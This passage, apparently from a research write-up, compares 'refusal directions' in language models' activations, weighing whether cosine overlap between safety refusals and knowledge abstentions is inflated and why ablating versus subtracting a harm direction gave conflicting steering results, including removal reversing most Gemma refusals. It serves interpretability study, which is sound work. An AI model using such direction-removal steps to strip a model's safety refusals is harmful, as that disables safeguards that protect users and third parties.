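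If the first possibility is right, the high cosines are closer to the truth, because better matching removes irrelevant differences. If either of the other two is right, they are inflated. Son and colleagues checked whether the shared sentence forms made knowledge and safety refusals look alike. The controls were even more similar to each other than the refusals were, so the sentence forms did not make the refusals distinctive. But we would also expect the controls to be more similar if both sets asked about organizations.

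To separate these explanations, a researcher could take the direction between two answerable questions that don't call for a refusal, such as "How can I find the phone number for the mayor?" and the same question about the city library. A high cosine between this direction and both refusal directions would mean that the edit itself accounts for much of the overlap. To test the effect of sensitive topics, the researcher could ask the knowledge questions about harmless subjects, such as the opening hours of an invented museum.

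### Why the steering results disagree

Aaliyan found that removing the safety direction left abstention on unknown facts intact, whereas Itai and colleagues found that subtracting the harm direction reduced it. The results may differ partly because the operations differ. Removing a direction eliminates only the activation's component along it, while subtracting a direction shifts the activation by a fixed amount, even if the activation had no component along it.

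Suppose a question about an invented athlete has a value of 1 along the harm direction. Removing the direction lowers the value to 0, but subtracting 16 units lowers it to −15, which the model may never produce without steering. Because the harm and knowledge directions have a cosine of 0.190, removal also shifts the activation by about 0.2 units along the knowledge direction, and subtraction shifts it by about 3. The smaller shift would probably change little, while the larger one could make the model answer. If this explanation is right, the two results are compatible, and the knowledge abstentions do not normally depend much on the harm direction.

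The Gemma results fit this less easily, because removal alone reversed more than half of the refusals in the categories unrelated to harm. Those requests were mostly about the model's abilities or were badly specified, so they may have more in common with harmful requests than questions about unknown facts do. The experiments also used different models, and different prompts to find their safety directions. Applying removal and subtraction to the same ambiguous, unknown and harmful prompts in one model would show how much of the disagreement comes from the method.
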